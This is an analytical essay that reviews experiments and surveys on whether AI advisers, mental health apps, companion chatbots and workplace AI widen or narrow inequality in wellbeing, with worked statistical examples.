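A support agent has one customer with one problem, and can often send the suggested reply as it stands. A business owner, by contrast, has to decide which problem to work on, choose among some two dozen suggestions, and spend money on one of them. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the Kenyan team's article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, argues that AI helps weaker people most with narrow tasks, and that open-ended problems reward good judgement.

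The systems also had different information. The call centre assistant drew on past support chats, including those of the company's best agents. The Kenyan adviser had access only to what owners typed into WhatsApp, with no record of what had worked for similar shops nearby. If this was the main reason the results differed, an adviser with access to a business's accounts and its competitors' prices might help weak owners too.

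Later experiments with well-defined tasks mostly agree with the call centre study. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a made-up business problem in late 2025, in which they had to answer an email from their boss using a short report. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, the gap was 0.14. In follow-up questions without the assistant, people who had used it did no worse than the others, but the more educated were ahead by 0.20. The assistant already had the report, so the task was very different from running a shop.

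Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. In early 2024, the company randomly gave about half of 5,940 new agents an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. The gap in customer ratings narrowed, partly because ratings rose for the weakest agents and partly because they fell for the top fifth. Customers of the top fifth also came back more often with the same problem. Top agents who used the assistant spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer.

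The distinction between narrow and open-ended tasks can't explain all the results, because they differ even within one occupation. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments in which less experienced software developers gained more from an AI coding assistant, and a study of over 160,000 developers in which experienced ones gained more. They also cite a theoretical model in which inequality can first fall and then rise, or the reverse, as AI improves. GPT-4 is far behind today's models, so the size of the Kenyan effects, and perhaps their direction, may be out of date. A closer test is a trial in Kampala, registered in June as *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026). It gives a random half of its entrepreneurs a customised AI model to help them understand their market and find customers.

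### From shillings to life satisfaction

If the Kenyan effects are real and the owners' incomes changed by the same percentages as their businesses' results, how much would the gap in life satisfaction grow?

Life satisfaction rises roughly in line with the logarithm of income, so a 10% raise does about as much for a poor person as for a rich one, though it is far less money. If b is the number of points of life satisfaction that go with a one-unit rise in log income, then

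change in life satisfaction = b × change in ln(income)

In the country comparisons by Goff, Helliwell and Mayraz, a tripling of GDP per capita was associated with about one extra point of satisfaction. Since ln 3 is 1.10, this gives one value of b, about 0.91.

| | Effect on business | Change in ln(income) | Change in life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong businesses | +15% | +0.14 | +0.13 |
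| Weak businesses | −10% | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Growth of the gap | | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The gap between the groups grows by about a fifth of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The overall spread changes much less, because most differences in satisfaction are unrelated to whether someone's business ranks in the top or bottom half. Suppose the owners' scores have a standard deviation of 2.3, the same as the worldwide figure, and owners of strong businesses start out one point more satisfied. The standard deviation then rises from 2.30 to 2.33. If both groups start out equally satisfied, it hardly changes. With 320 owners in each arm of a trial, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.1 between the arms' standard deviations, so this experiment could not have detected the change even if it had measured life satisfaction.

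The effects are small, but they could still change the verdict on the adviser. Average satisfaction rises by less than 0.02 points, so someone who cares only about the total would narrowly approve, but anyone who gives the weak group's points at least a third more weight than the strong group's would not. With the Kolm–Pollak function and groups one point apart, the weak group's points get that much extra weight once κ is above about 0.28.

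The value of b is uncertain. Rich countries differ from poor ones in much besides income, so 0.91 may be too high for a comparison of individuals. *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth* (Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers, 2010) found that richer people are more satisfied than poorer people in the same country, and that the relationship is similar in most countries. That is some reason to expect a similar relationship in Kenya, but it doesn't prove that extra money causes the extra satisfaction. The results also cover only about two months, and people may not adjust their view of their whole life to one good or bad season. If a business brings in half of a household's income, the effects are about half as large.

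Using a logarithm also makes zeros a problem. Otis and colleagues had planned to analyse their data both in shillings and on a scale close to logarithmic, but they base their conclusions on the shillings. On the near-logarithmic scale, a business with no sales in a given week becomes an extreme outlier, much as a single score of 0 does in Atkinson's function. They acknowledge in the 2024 working paper that the results were weakest on that scale. The calculation above avoids zeros by applying one percentage to each whole group, but the owners with no sales may be those whose wellbeing suffered most.

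Income also misses many of the ways an adviser could affect someone's life. Helliwell, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2009) found that social circumstances, as well as income, help explain differences in life satisfaction within and between countries. An owner who no longer has to make every decision alone might sleep better even if profits stay flat. The closest measures of this in the Kenyan surveys were questions about how often owners felt rushed and whether they felt judged when they asked for advice. The adviser had no clear effect on answers to the sets of questions that included these.

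Wellbeing also depends on security and status. A 10% loss is more frightening for an owner who has no savings and may have to close than for one with savings, but a formula based on average percentages gives both losses the same weight. An owner whose sales hold steady may still feel worse off if the shop across the road is suddenly thriving.

That shop may even have succeeded at the owner's expense. The participants lived all over Kenya and so rarely competed with one another, but they did compete with businesses outside the experiment, and nobody recorded those businesses' losses. Nobody measured how much customers gained when weak businesses cut their prices, either. Some of those customers were probably poorer than the owners, so part of the apparent harm to the worse off was probably a transfer to people who had even less.

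## An AI mental health app for distressed women in Mexico

The Kenyan researchers measured sales and profits, and estimating life satisfaction from those required a chain of assumptions. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) measured wellbeing directly, in a trial of an AI app for women in psychological distress. Such an app should narrow the spread of wellbeing, because the people it helps start near the bottom. How much it does so depends on which of them benefit and how many distressed people use it.

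### Six months with the app

Mindsurf is a commercial app based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and do more of what lifts their mood. It has a chatbot, a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments. In spring 2025, the researchers recruited 1,964 women aged 18 to 50 through Facebook and Instagram ads. All had household incomes below about $1,435 a month and scored at least 3 on the PHQ-4, the short scale of anxiety and low mood. A random half got free access, and the rest had to wait six months.

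In surveys after one, two and six months, women with access scored 0.29 standard deviations better on an index of depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing. Their WHO-5 wellbeing scores were 5.3 points higher than the control group's average of 35.6 out of 100. They slept about ten minutes longer a night and missed 16% fewer days of work. Experts had forecast less than half the gain in mental health.

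The women rated their own mental health and knew whether they had the app, so expectations may explain part of the gain. To check, Angelucci and colleagues told a random fifth of respondents that the study expected the app to help, then repeated some of the questions. Users who heard this did not report better mental health than other users, which is some evidence against this explanation. But keeping a mood diary could also change how people use a rating scale, and this check would not detect that.

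Access costs about $1 a month per user, or $6 over six months. In that time, women with the app missed about two fewer days of work, worth $35 at Mexico's minimum wage. Angelucci and colleagues estimate that total benefits, including the value of reduced depression, are about 400 times the cost. With the app, 50% of women had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% without it. Over half a year, that difference comes to 0.06 years of depression per woman. The researchers multiply this by 0.396, a standard weight for how disabling moderate depression is, and by $100,000, the value they assign to a year of healthy life.

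This method counts a woman whose depression score drops from 10 to 9 as fully recovered. It also values a year of healthy life at $100,000, which is high for a country where the minimum wage is $17 a day. The women also saw therapists more often, and including the cost of those visits lowers the benefit-cost ratio to 65. Even if a year of healthy life were worth only $10,000, the benefits would still be about seven times the cost.

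### Less use, lasting gains

The share of women with access who used the app fell from 82% in the first week to 36% by week 8 and 10% by week 26. The gain in mental health after six months was still 0.25 standard deviations.

The researchers also randomised how long access lasted. Women who had the app for six months used it for 242 minutes in total, compared with 174 for women who had it for three months, but their mental health was no better. Angelucci and colleagues think users learned habits early and kept them. After six months, women in the app group still did breathing exercises and followed a sleep routine on more days a week than the control group.

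Minutes of use would therefore measure wellbeing as poorly here as visits do at LinkedIn. A company that judged Mindsurf by how many people were still using it in week 26 would think the app had failed. A company that sells monthly subscriptions also earns little from a user who learns what she needs and cancels.

### Gains by severity

| Distress at the start (PHQ-4 score) | Gain in mental health, in standard deviations | Standard error | Increase in share who saw a therapist in the past month |
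|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (3–5) | 0.208 | 0.036 | 2 points (not significant) |
| Moderate (6–8) | 0.420 | 0.042 | 7 points |
| Severe (9–12) | 0.280 | 0.055 | 8 points |

Women with moderate distress gained the most. When Angelucci and colleagues use a broader measure of how the women started out, which also includes stress and wellbeing, the women who started out worse off gained more. A woman one standard deviation below the sample's average gained about 0.36, and a woman one standard deviation above it gained about 0.22. In both analyses the worst off gained a good deal. The app also reduced the share of women with severe depression by 2.7 percentage points, from about 10%, and the share with severe anxiety by 2.3 points, from about 16%. This doesn't prove that nobody got worse, since a few women could have got worse while a larger number improved.

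Angelucci and colleagues do not report effects by income or education. About 63% of the women had some tertiary education, so the results may not hold for the least educated women.

The trial shows no sign that the app brought the women's scores closer together. The published WHO-5 results give only the share of women in each of five bands, but placing each woman at the midpoint of her band gives a standard deviation of about 20 without the app and 21 with it. That difference may be chance, and the scale's floor at 0 probably compresses the control group's low scores. The share in the lowest band fell from 34% to 24%, while the share in the top two rose from 5% to 8.5%. If the app narrows the spread of wellbeing, it does so by moving distressed women closer to people outside the trial.

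### Trials with students and the general public

In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to an AI platform called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, the Kai group had improved on the WHO-5 wellbeing index by 9.2 points more than the waiting-list group and 5.7 points more than the therapy group. The Kai group's life satisfaction also improved. About 35% of each group had dropped out by the follow-up three months later, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

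*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), by the same team, covers 977 students, apparently from the same trial, and gives the standard deviations in each group. For life satisfaction, on a scale where students averaged about 28, the standard deviation fell from 4.39 to 4.23 with Kai and from 4.53 to 4.36 on the waiting list. These drops were nearly identical, so Kai had no visible effect on the spread. But with about 330 students in each group, chance would typically make the standard deviations differ by about 0.2, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

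WHO-5 scores were already more spread out in the Kai group than on the waiting list before anyone used Kai, with standard deviations of 16.6 and 12.5. After 12 weeks, the standard deviations were 17.6 and 12.8, so most of the later difference was there from the start. Random assignment should almost never produce such a large starting difference between groups of this size, which is a reason for caution about the trial's wellbeing results.

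Kai seemed to help lonelier students more. It raised WHO-5 scores by 9.4 points among students with high loneliness and by 4.9 among those with low loneliness. The p-value for this difference was 0.04, but the team tested four characteristics against five outcomes, so we would expect about one result this strong by chance. The evidence that lonelier students had larger reductions in anxiety and depression is much stronger. The trial excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal, had psychosis, or was already receiving therapy or psychiatric medication, so it left out many of the worst off.

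In *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, Schöne, Salecha and colleagues had 2,922 people talk to a chatbot. Four versions guided them through an exercise, such as savouring a good memory or expressing gratitude to a friend, and a fifth served as the control. All four exercises improved life satisfaction and mood in the short term, including among people who started with high anxiety or depression. Because the control group also talked to a chatbot, participants' expectations are less likely to explain these gains than those in the trials with waiting lists.

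Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested an app called Flourish on 486 students at three US campuses. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings and less loneliness than the control group, but no less depression or anxiety. The researchers found no significant differences in effect by demographics or initial mental health. (Two of them work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third owns shares in it.)

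### Why finding no difference proves little

The campus trial was too small to establish that Flourish helps everyone about equally, though its result might suggest this. Suppose a trial estimates an app's overall effect with a standard error of s. If researchers split the sample in half, the estimate for each half has a standard error of about √2 × s, and the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 2s. Detecting a difference between the halves as large as the overall effect would therefore require four times as many people as detecting the effect itself.

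In the campus trial, the gain in positive feelings after six weeks was 0.33 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.11. If Flourish raised positive feelings twice as much in the half of students with worse mental health, by 0.44 compared with 0.22 in the other half, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.21. A simple comparison of the two halves would then have less than a one in five chance of finding the difference significant at the 5% level. Cachia and colleagues were right to correct for multiple comparisons, but the correction would make that chance even smaller.

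The Mexican trial was four times as large, but its results still don't show whether severely distressed women gained more than mildly distressed ones. The difference in the table is 0.072, with a standard error of √(0.036² + 0.055²), or 0.066. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.20, so women with severe distress may have gained slightly less than women with mild distress or about twice as much. Researchers should publish this interval, because reporting only that a difference was "not significant" hides the range.

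### How far the gains reach

To estimate an app's effect on a whole population, suppose a fifth of people are distressed and have an average life satisfaction of 4, while everyone else averages 7.5. Let the standard deviation within each group be 1.5. If p is the distressed share and d is the gap between the two averages, then

variance = 1.5² + p(1 − p)d²

With p = 0.2 and d = 3.5, the variance is 4.21 and the standard deviation is 2.05.

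The Mexican trial did not measure life satisfaction, so we have to assume that a gain of 0.3 standard deviations in mental health brings an equal gain in life satisfaction. At 1.5 points per standard deviation, that gain is 0.45 points.

| Who gains 0.45 points | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.80 | 2.05 |
| All distressed people | 6.89 | 1.93 |
| A tenth of distressed people | 6.81 | 2.04 |
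| A tenth of distressed people and a fifth of everyone else | 6.88 | 2.07 |

(The last two rows include a small addition for the new differences between users and non-users within each group.)

If every distressed person gains, the spread narrows noticeably. If only a tenth gain, the spread barely changes, even though the app works just as well for each user. In the last row, contented people are twice as likely to use the app, and the spread widens. The mean is almost the same as when every distressed person gains, so a company that tracked only the mean could hardly tell the two cases apart.

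A tenth may be a realistic figure. Angelucci and colleagues cite an estimate that one in ten people in the United States has a mental health app on their phone, though this doesn't show how many of those people are distressed. In a national survey by Schöne and colleagues, half of US adults were interested in using chatbots with proven benefits for mental health support, but being interested in a chatbot takes less effort than using one.

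*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a London trial that offered an app called Wysa to patients waiting for talking therapy. Although these patients had already asked for help, only 99 of the 625 invited agreed to take part. Some of those who declined may have been refusing the study rather than the app. The researchers randomised 76 patients, then lost touch with 30. Depression scores changed by about 2.6 points on average both with and without Wysa, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect.

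In Mexico, 825,727 people saw the advertisements, fewer than 4% clicked on them, and fewer than 1% completed the first questionnaire. These figures show how selective the sample was. They don't measure demand for Mindsurf, because the advertisements were for a study of emotional wellbeing and did not mention an app, and many people who saw them were presumably not distressed. A woman too depressed to answer an advertisement would not have been in the trial, and the app might help her less, or she might never open it.

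Among the women who took part, the most distressed quarter used the app less than the middle half but more than the least distressed quarter. Getting the most distressed women to install such an app may be harder than getting them to use it. Those who never install one may still confide in a general chatbot or an AI companion, so counting downloads of mental health apps could miss much of AI's effect on them.

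## Chatbots, companionship and loneliness

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. In September 2026, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, researchers in Singapore, argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* that companions tend to help people who already have friends and harm people who don't. If they are right, companions could widen the spread of wellbeing without making the average user worse off.

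The argument also matters for ordinary chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* and found that 33% had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. Far more had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT for this (68%) than a dedicated companion (5%).

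### Two opposite predictions

The Singapore paper, *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, proposes a framework based on earlier studies. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), a blog post about the paper, the researchers think well-connected people use companions as a supplement, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation or to calm down when no friend is free. They think isolated people use companions as a substitute for company, get less practice with other people, and gradually lose social skills. The paper reports no new experiment and doesn't claim to establish causation.

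In 2002, the psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with little support. They called this a "rich get richer" pattern. Kraut also co-authored two of the chatbot studies below.

The social compensation hypothesis predicts the opposite: companions should narrow the spread, because people with few friends gain the most from a chatbot that gives them company they otherwise lack. Both hypotheses predict that isolated people will turn to companions more often, so finding that they do supports neither over the other. The hypotheses differ on how isolated people fare after using companions.

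Suppose L is how far someone's loneliness was above the average before they started using a chatbot, and

effect on later loneliness = b + d × L

Then b is the average effect. If d is positive, the chatbot widens the gap between lonely people and everyone else, as the Singapore researchers fear, and if d is negative, it narrows the gap. Most studies estimate only b.

### Companionship on Character.AI

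*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters, and 237 of them also donated their chats. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the site, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". In 80% of the donated conversations, users sought emotional or social support.

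People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, by about 3 percentage points for a network one standard deviation smaller. Those who gave this reason scored 0.48 lower on a standardised wellbeing scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). The gap was larger among people who used the chatbots intensively or told them more about themselves.

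This survey allows a rough check on d. The researchers found no evidence that companionship use is associated with especially low wellbeing among people with small networks.

Stanford's own news article, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), gives a different impression. It summarises the finding as people with limited networks having "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The researchers surveyed each person once, so they can't know how anyone felt beforehand. The article also describes a link between intense use and poor wellbeing among people with small networks, which was strongest when they came for companionship. That link would fit the Singapore argument, but it would also be consistent with companions doing these people no harm.

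### Why lonely users don't prove that chatbots cause loneliness

In the population from the section on mental health apps, a fifth of people are distressed and average 4 for life satisfaction, while everyone else averages 7.5. Suppose that half of the distressed people and a tenth of everyone else use a companion chatbot, and that it raises each user's life satisfaction by 0.3 points.

| Average life satisfaction | Users | Non-users |
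|---|---|---|
| Distressed people | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Everyone else | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Both groups together | 5.9 | 7.1 |

Users are 1.2 points less satisfied than non-users, although the companion helped every one of them. It also reduced the standard deviation of satisfaction from 2.05 to 2.02, because many of its users started near the bottom. A researcher who had only the last row would probably conclude that the companion was harming people.

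Statistical adjustments help only if they capture whatever leads people to use chatbots. Adjusting for the number of close friends would not account for a bereavement, or for depression that leaves someone with the same friends but no energy to call them.

Following the same people over time gives better evidence of whether chatbot use leads to loneliness. A year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries found that people who increased their use of social chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated. But on a broader and more stable measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, while chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The researchers called their analyses exploratory. Lonely people seem to seek out chatbots, but the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier depends on the measure of loneliness.

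### Chosen use in a randomised trial

A randomised trial solves this problem only for the factors that researchers randomise. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

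A draft from March 2025 reported that some of these conditions affected loneliness, but in the revised paper none had a significant effect. The revised paper still found that people who spent more time using ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more.

Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, and their average daily use ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT for longer and finish the month lonelier. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that can't account for a later break-up. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it leaves people lonelier than not using it.

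The March draft did examine starting levels. For each extra point of loneliness at the start, people were 0.88 points lonelier at the end, so those who began very lonely had moved towards the average. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT narrowed the spread, because some people will have filled in the first survey during an unusually bad week and would probably have scored better a month later anyway. Fang and colleagues mention this possibility.

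I would not rely on another result in the draft as evidence for or against the Singapore argument. Personal conversations reportedly reduced socialising among people who already socialised little, which would support the argument directly. But the coefficient is −0.04, and if it shows how the effect changes with initial socialising, the negative sign means that socialising fell most among the most sociable people. The p-value was 0.02, in an analysis that tested many such combinations. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* reports that Fang has suggested a follow-up that screens for people who are already severely lonely, which would be a much better test.

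### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly selected 306 of them and paid them to give up AI assistants for 14 days. The other 319 gave them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked for cheating.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The difference was 0.16 two weeks after the experiment, among the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt more supported. Their mood and general psychological wellbeing did not improve significantly, so the result may not carry over to life satisfaction.

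The dropout rate was higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%), probably because the two-week group could earn a bonus of $80 and the others less than $6. If the extra dropouts were people whose loneliness was falling, losing them would exaggerate the effect. But to account for the whole effect, their loneliness would have to have fallen by roughly 0.7 standard deviations more than that of the people who stayed, which seems unlikely.

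Few of these people were looking for a companion. Productivity was the most frequent reason to use ChatGPT for 84% of them, and about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think AI replaces small exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. People in the two-week group said in about 8% of written answers that they had turned to other people for help or company they would normally have sought from AI.

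If AI makes people lonelier by replacing questions they would have asked relatives and colleagues, well-connected people have the most to lose. Someone who lives and works alone has fewer such exchanges to replace. AI could then make well-connected people somewhat lonelier and leave isolated people about as lonely as before, which would narrow the gap between them without helping the isolated.

But the opposite is also possible, since a person with only two conversations a week may feel the loss of one badly. Zhao and colleagues found that the effect didn't vary with daily use but was larger among long-standing users. They didn't test whether it varied with how lonely people were at the start, so their main result is an estimate of b.

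The sample may also leave out the people who matter most to the Singapore argument. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and a person whose only regular conversation is with a chatbot might well refuse.

### Someone with nobody to text

Whether a chatbot helps depends on what it replaces. In one trial, people who texted a random stranger did better than people who texted a chatbot. This result is useful to a university or health service, which could pair lonely people with each other instead of giving them an app. A random stranger is the right comparison for that choice because even people without friends can be paired with one.

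For someone at home with nobody to text, the alternative to a chatbot is more likely to be television than a conversation with a stranger. A chatbot that helps them less than a stranger would may still help more than television. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session, and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely than a control group. This is some evidence of short-term relief, but the analysis covers only people who completed all seven days, and anyone the chatbot bored or annoyed may have dropped out.

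An invented example shows why we can't use short-term relief to choose between the two hypotheses. Suppose an evening with a friend is worth 3 points of wellbeing, an evening with a chatbot 1, and an evening alone 0. A sociable person who swaps a friend for a chatbot loses 2 points, and an isolated person who would have been alone gains 1, so the chatbot narrows the spread of wellbeing that evening.

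Suppose the isolated person could instead have gone to a club, with a one in a hundred chance of making a friend who would add 3 to every later evening. Going out is worth nothing that night but an average of 0.03 on each later evening, so it takes 34 evenings for its total value to exceed that of the evening with the chatbot. A four-week trial would end too early to detect the loss from choosing the chatbot.

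The Singapore argument depends on something like this second case. Isolated people have little company to give up now, so the harm has to come mainly from friendships they never form or skills they lose. That is plausible, but this kind of harm is the hardest to measure, and none of the trials here ran long enough to measure it.

### An average effect of zero

Kirk and colleagues followed their survey with a trial that comes closest to testing the design of companions. For four weeks, 1,996 people talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity with a steering vector, which they could turn up or down to make the model friendlier or more formal, and gave five groups different settings. Half of the participants discussed personal and emotional topics, and half discussed UK politics.

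By the end, the friendlier versions had no measurable effect on emotional health compared with the more formal ones (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The effect on social health, which combines loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 and also not significant. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06) than those who discussed politics.

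People who used the friendlier versions became more attached. They were sadder when each week's conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a formal one. If the people affected are mostly lonely, AI companions could later widen the distribution of wellbeing, even though health had not changed after a month.

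These health effects are averages, and the spread can change a lot even when the average effect is zero. Suppose the friendlier versions lowered emotional health by 0.1 standard deviations in the half of participants who started out worse, and raised it by 0.1 in the other half. The average effect would be zero, but the standard deviation would rise by about 8% if scores follow a bell curve.

So the evidence supports the Singapore researchers' claim about who turns to chatbots for company better than their claim about how chatbots affect those people. The results here neither show nor rule out that companion chatbots harm isolated people more than others.

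Kirk and colleagues could answer part of this question without another trial, because they measured everyone's emotional health and loneliness beforehand. Their confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.025 for the average effect, and therefore about 0.05 for the difference between the two halves. The difference in the example is 0.2, four times its standard error, so they would almost certainly detect it. The comparison would show whether a friendlier chatbot widens the gap over a month. Testing whether having a chatbot at all widens it would require a group without one, like the two-week group in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, with participants split by how lonely they were at the start.

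## AI at work in national surveys and an Irish simulation

Whether AI widens the spread of wellbeing depends partly on who uses it, and in the United States people in richer households are much more likely to use it. The U.S. Census Bureau (2026) collected data on AI use from a sample of about 30,000 households in June 2025. In households with incomes of $150,000 or more, 76.7% of adults reported using AI, compared with 40.2% in households under $25,000, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*.

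These adults answered for everyone at home, and richer households tend to have more members, which probably exaggerates the adoption gap. If each person had a 40% chance of using AI, independently of the others, 40% of people living alone would report AI use, but 78% of people in three-person households would. But the gap is also large when workers answer only for themselves. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* (Bather, Cuevas and colleagues, 2026) analysed a March 2026 survey whose figures imply that about 29% of workers with household incomes under $50,000 had used AI at work, compared with 73% of those with household incomes of $150,000 or more.

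If we take the June 2025 figures at face value, each user in the poorest households would need to gain about 1.9 times as much as each user in the richest for the two groups to gain equally on average. But AEI's *Who benefits from AI* reports that, among people who had used AI, 53% of those above $150,000 said it made them more productive, compared with 30% of those under $25,000. Multiplying these shares by the adoption figures gives the share of each whole group that reports a productivity gain, roughly 41% of the richest and 12% of the poorest, so the gap in reported benefits is wider than the gap in use. These figures measure perceived productivity, not life satisfaction.

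The gap also varies between products. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that 24% of US adults live in households earning under $50,000. In its survey, quoted in beSpacific's *Claude users skew towards higher-income households; Meta towards lower-income*, the share was 7% among weekly users of Claude and 32% among users of Meta AI. A company therefore can't assume the national adoption gap applies to its product.

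*Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, a regression analysis of 7,209 adults in the June 2025 survey, finds that income predicts whether people use AI but only weakly predicts how many uses they find for it. However, *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) reports that higher earners use AI more often. In early 2026, nearly 46% of US employees earning $180,000 or more used it at work several times a week, compared with about 19% of those earning under $48,000. Since 2024, growth in frequent use has come mainly from people who already used AI occasionally, so getting more people to try AI wouldn't necessarily close the gap.

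### AI users and good jobs

In Gallup's *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (October 2026), Jones reported that AI users were more likely to already hold "quality jobs", meaning jobs that do well on pay and benefits, safety and respect, chances to advance, a say in decisions, and manageable schedules. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) surveyed more than 17,000 workers and found that 41% had such a job. The share was 52% among employees who used AI at least weekly and 32% among those who never used it.

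Published survey figures fit the view that people usually have good jobs before they start using AI, rather than AI making their jobs better. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of employees in the study used AI at work at least weekly and 54% had not used it, which leaves 18% who used it less than weekly. For the overall share of employees in quality jobs to be 41%, about half of these occasional users must hold such jobs, much the same as among weekly users. If using AI improved people's jobs, weekly users should be clearly ahead. The estimate for occasional users is rough because the published figures are rounded.

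People who don't use AI are also significantly more likely to be laid off, according to Gallup data reported in Human Resources Director's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs* (2026). But if non-users hold worse jobs to begin with, many of them might have faced a higher risk anyway.

### Life satisfaction with and without AI at work

Bather and colleagues come closest to measuring wellbeing directly. Among 6,238 employed US adults, average life satisfaction was 7.1 for those who used AI at work and 6.7 for those who didn't. Adjusting for age, income, education, occupation, remote work and other characteristics hardly changed the link between satisfaction and the number of tasks people used AI for. But they surveyed everyone only once and did not adjust for health or most aspects of job quality.

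Even if AI had caused the entire difference of 0.4 points, it would barely have widened the spread. If all workers would have averaged 6.7 without AI, with a standard deviation of 2, raising half of them by 0.4 points would add ½ × ½ × 0.4², or 0.04, to the variance of 4, and the standard deviation would go from 2.00 to 2.01. AI could change the spread more by affecting people differently within each group. The Census Bureau releases the individual answers, so researchers could check by comparing the full distributions for users and non-users at each income level. The two groups would still differ in other ways, though.

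Workers were 13% more likely to feel lonely for each standard deviation increase in the number of tasks they used AI for. The link was weak until the researchers adjusted for income and education, because AI users have higher incomes and workers with higher incomes tend to be less lonely. This fits the experiment in which people became less lonely after giving up AI for two weeks, though lonely workers may also consult AI because they have fewer colleagues to ask.

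In Europe, by contrast, *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* finds that workplace exposure to AI goes with slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security among more than 8,000 employees in 27 countries. One likely reason is that the two surveys measured different things. The Census Bureau asked which tasks people had used AI for, while the European measure includes software that allocates work and tracks employees. A warehouse worker whose shifts are set by an algorithm may have lost some control over the day, but may still answer "no" when asked about using AI. If monitoring software is more common in low-paid jobs, a survey of AI use could miss some of the harm to people who are already badly off.

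### Studies that follow workers

Giuntella, König and Stella (2025, *Scientific Reports*) used German panel data from 2000 to 2020 to compare workers in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. If the two groups' wellbeing moves in parallel until AI spreads and then diverges, AI is a plausible cause. The researchers found no clear harm on average, and some improvement in physical health among workers without degrees. When they used workers' own reports of exposure instead, they found signs of a small negative effect on wellbeing.

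Neither measure of exposure is ideal. Occupation-level scores count people as exposed even if they never use AI, and self-reports may be skewed because unhappy workers may be quicker to notice and report new technology. The German data also end two years before the release of ChatGPT, so they cover almost none of the AI that office workers use today.

*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) uses a national survey of 5,742 Finnish employees from 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. The 9% who worked with AI themselves scored 0.13 points higher on a five-point job satisfaction scale than employees in workplaces without AI. After adjustments for occupation, education, health and other characteristics, the difference was 0.05 and no longer significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.14, which rules out a large average effect but not a modest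 benefit. AI users were also more enthusiastic about their work, but enthusiastic people may be more likely to volunteer to try new tools.

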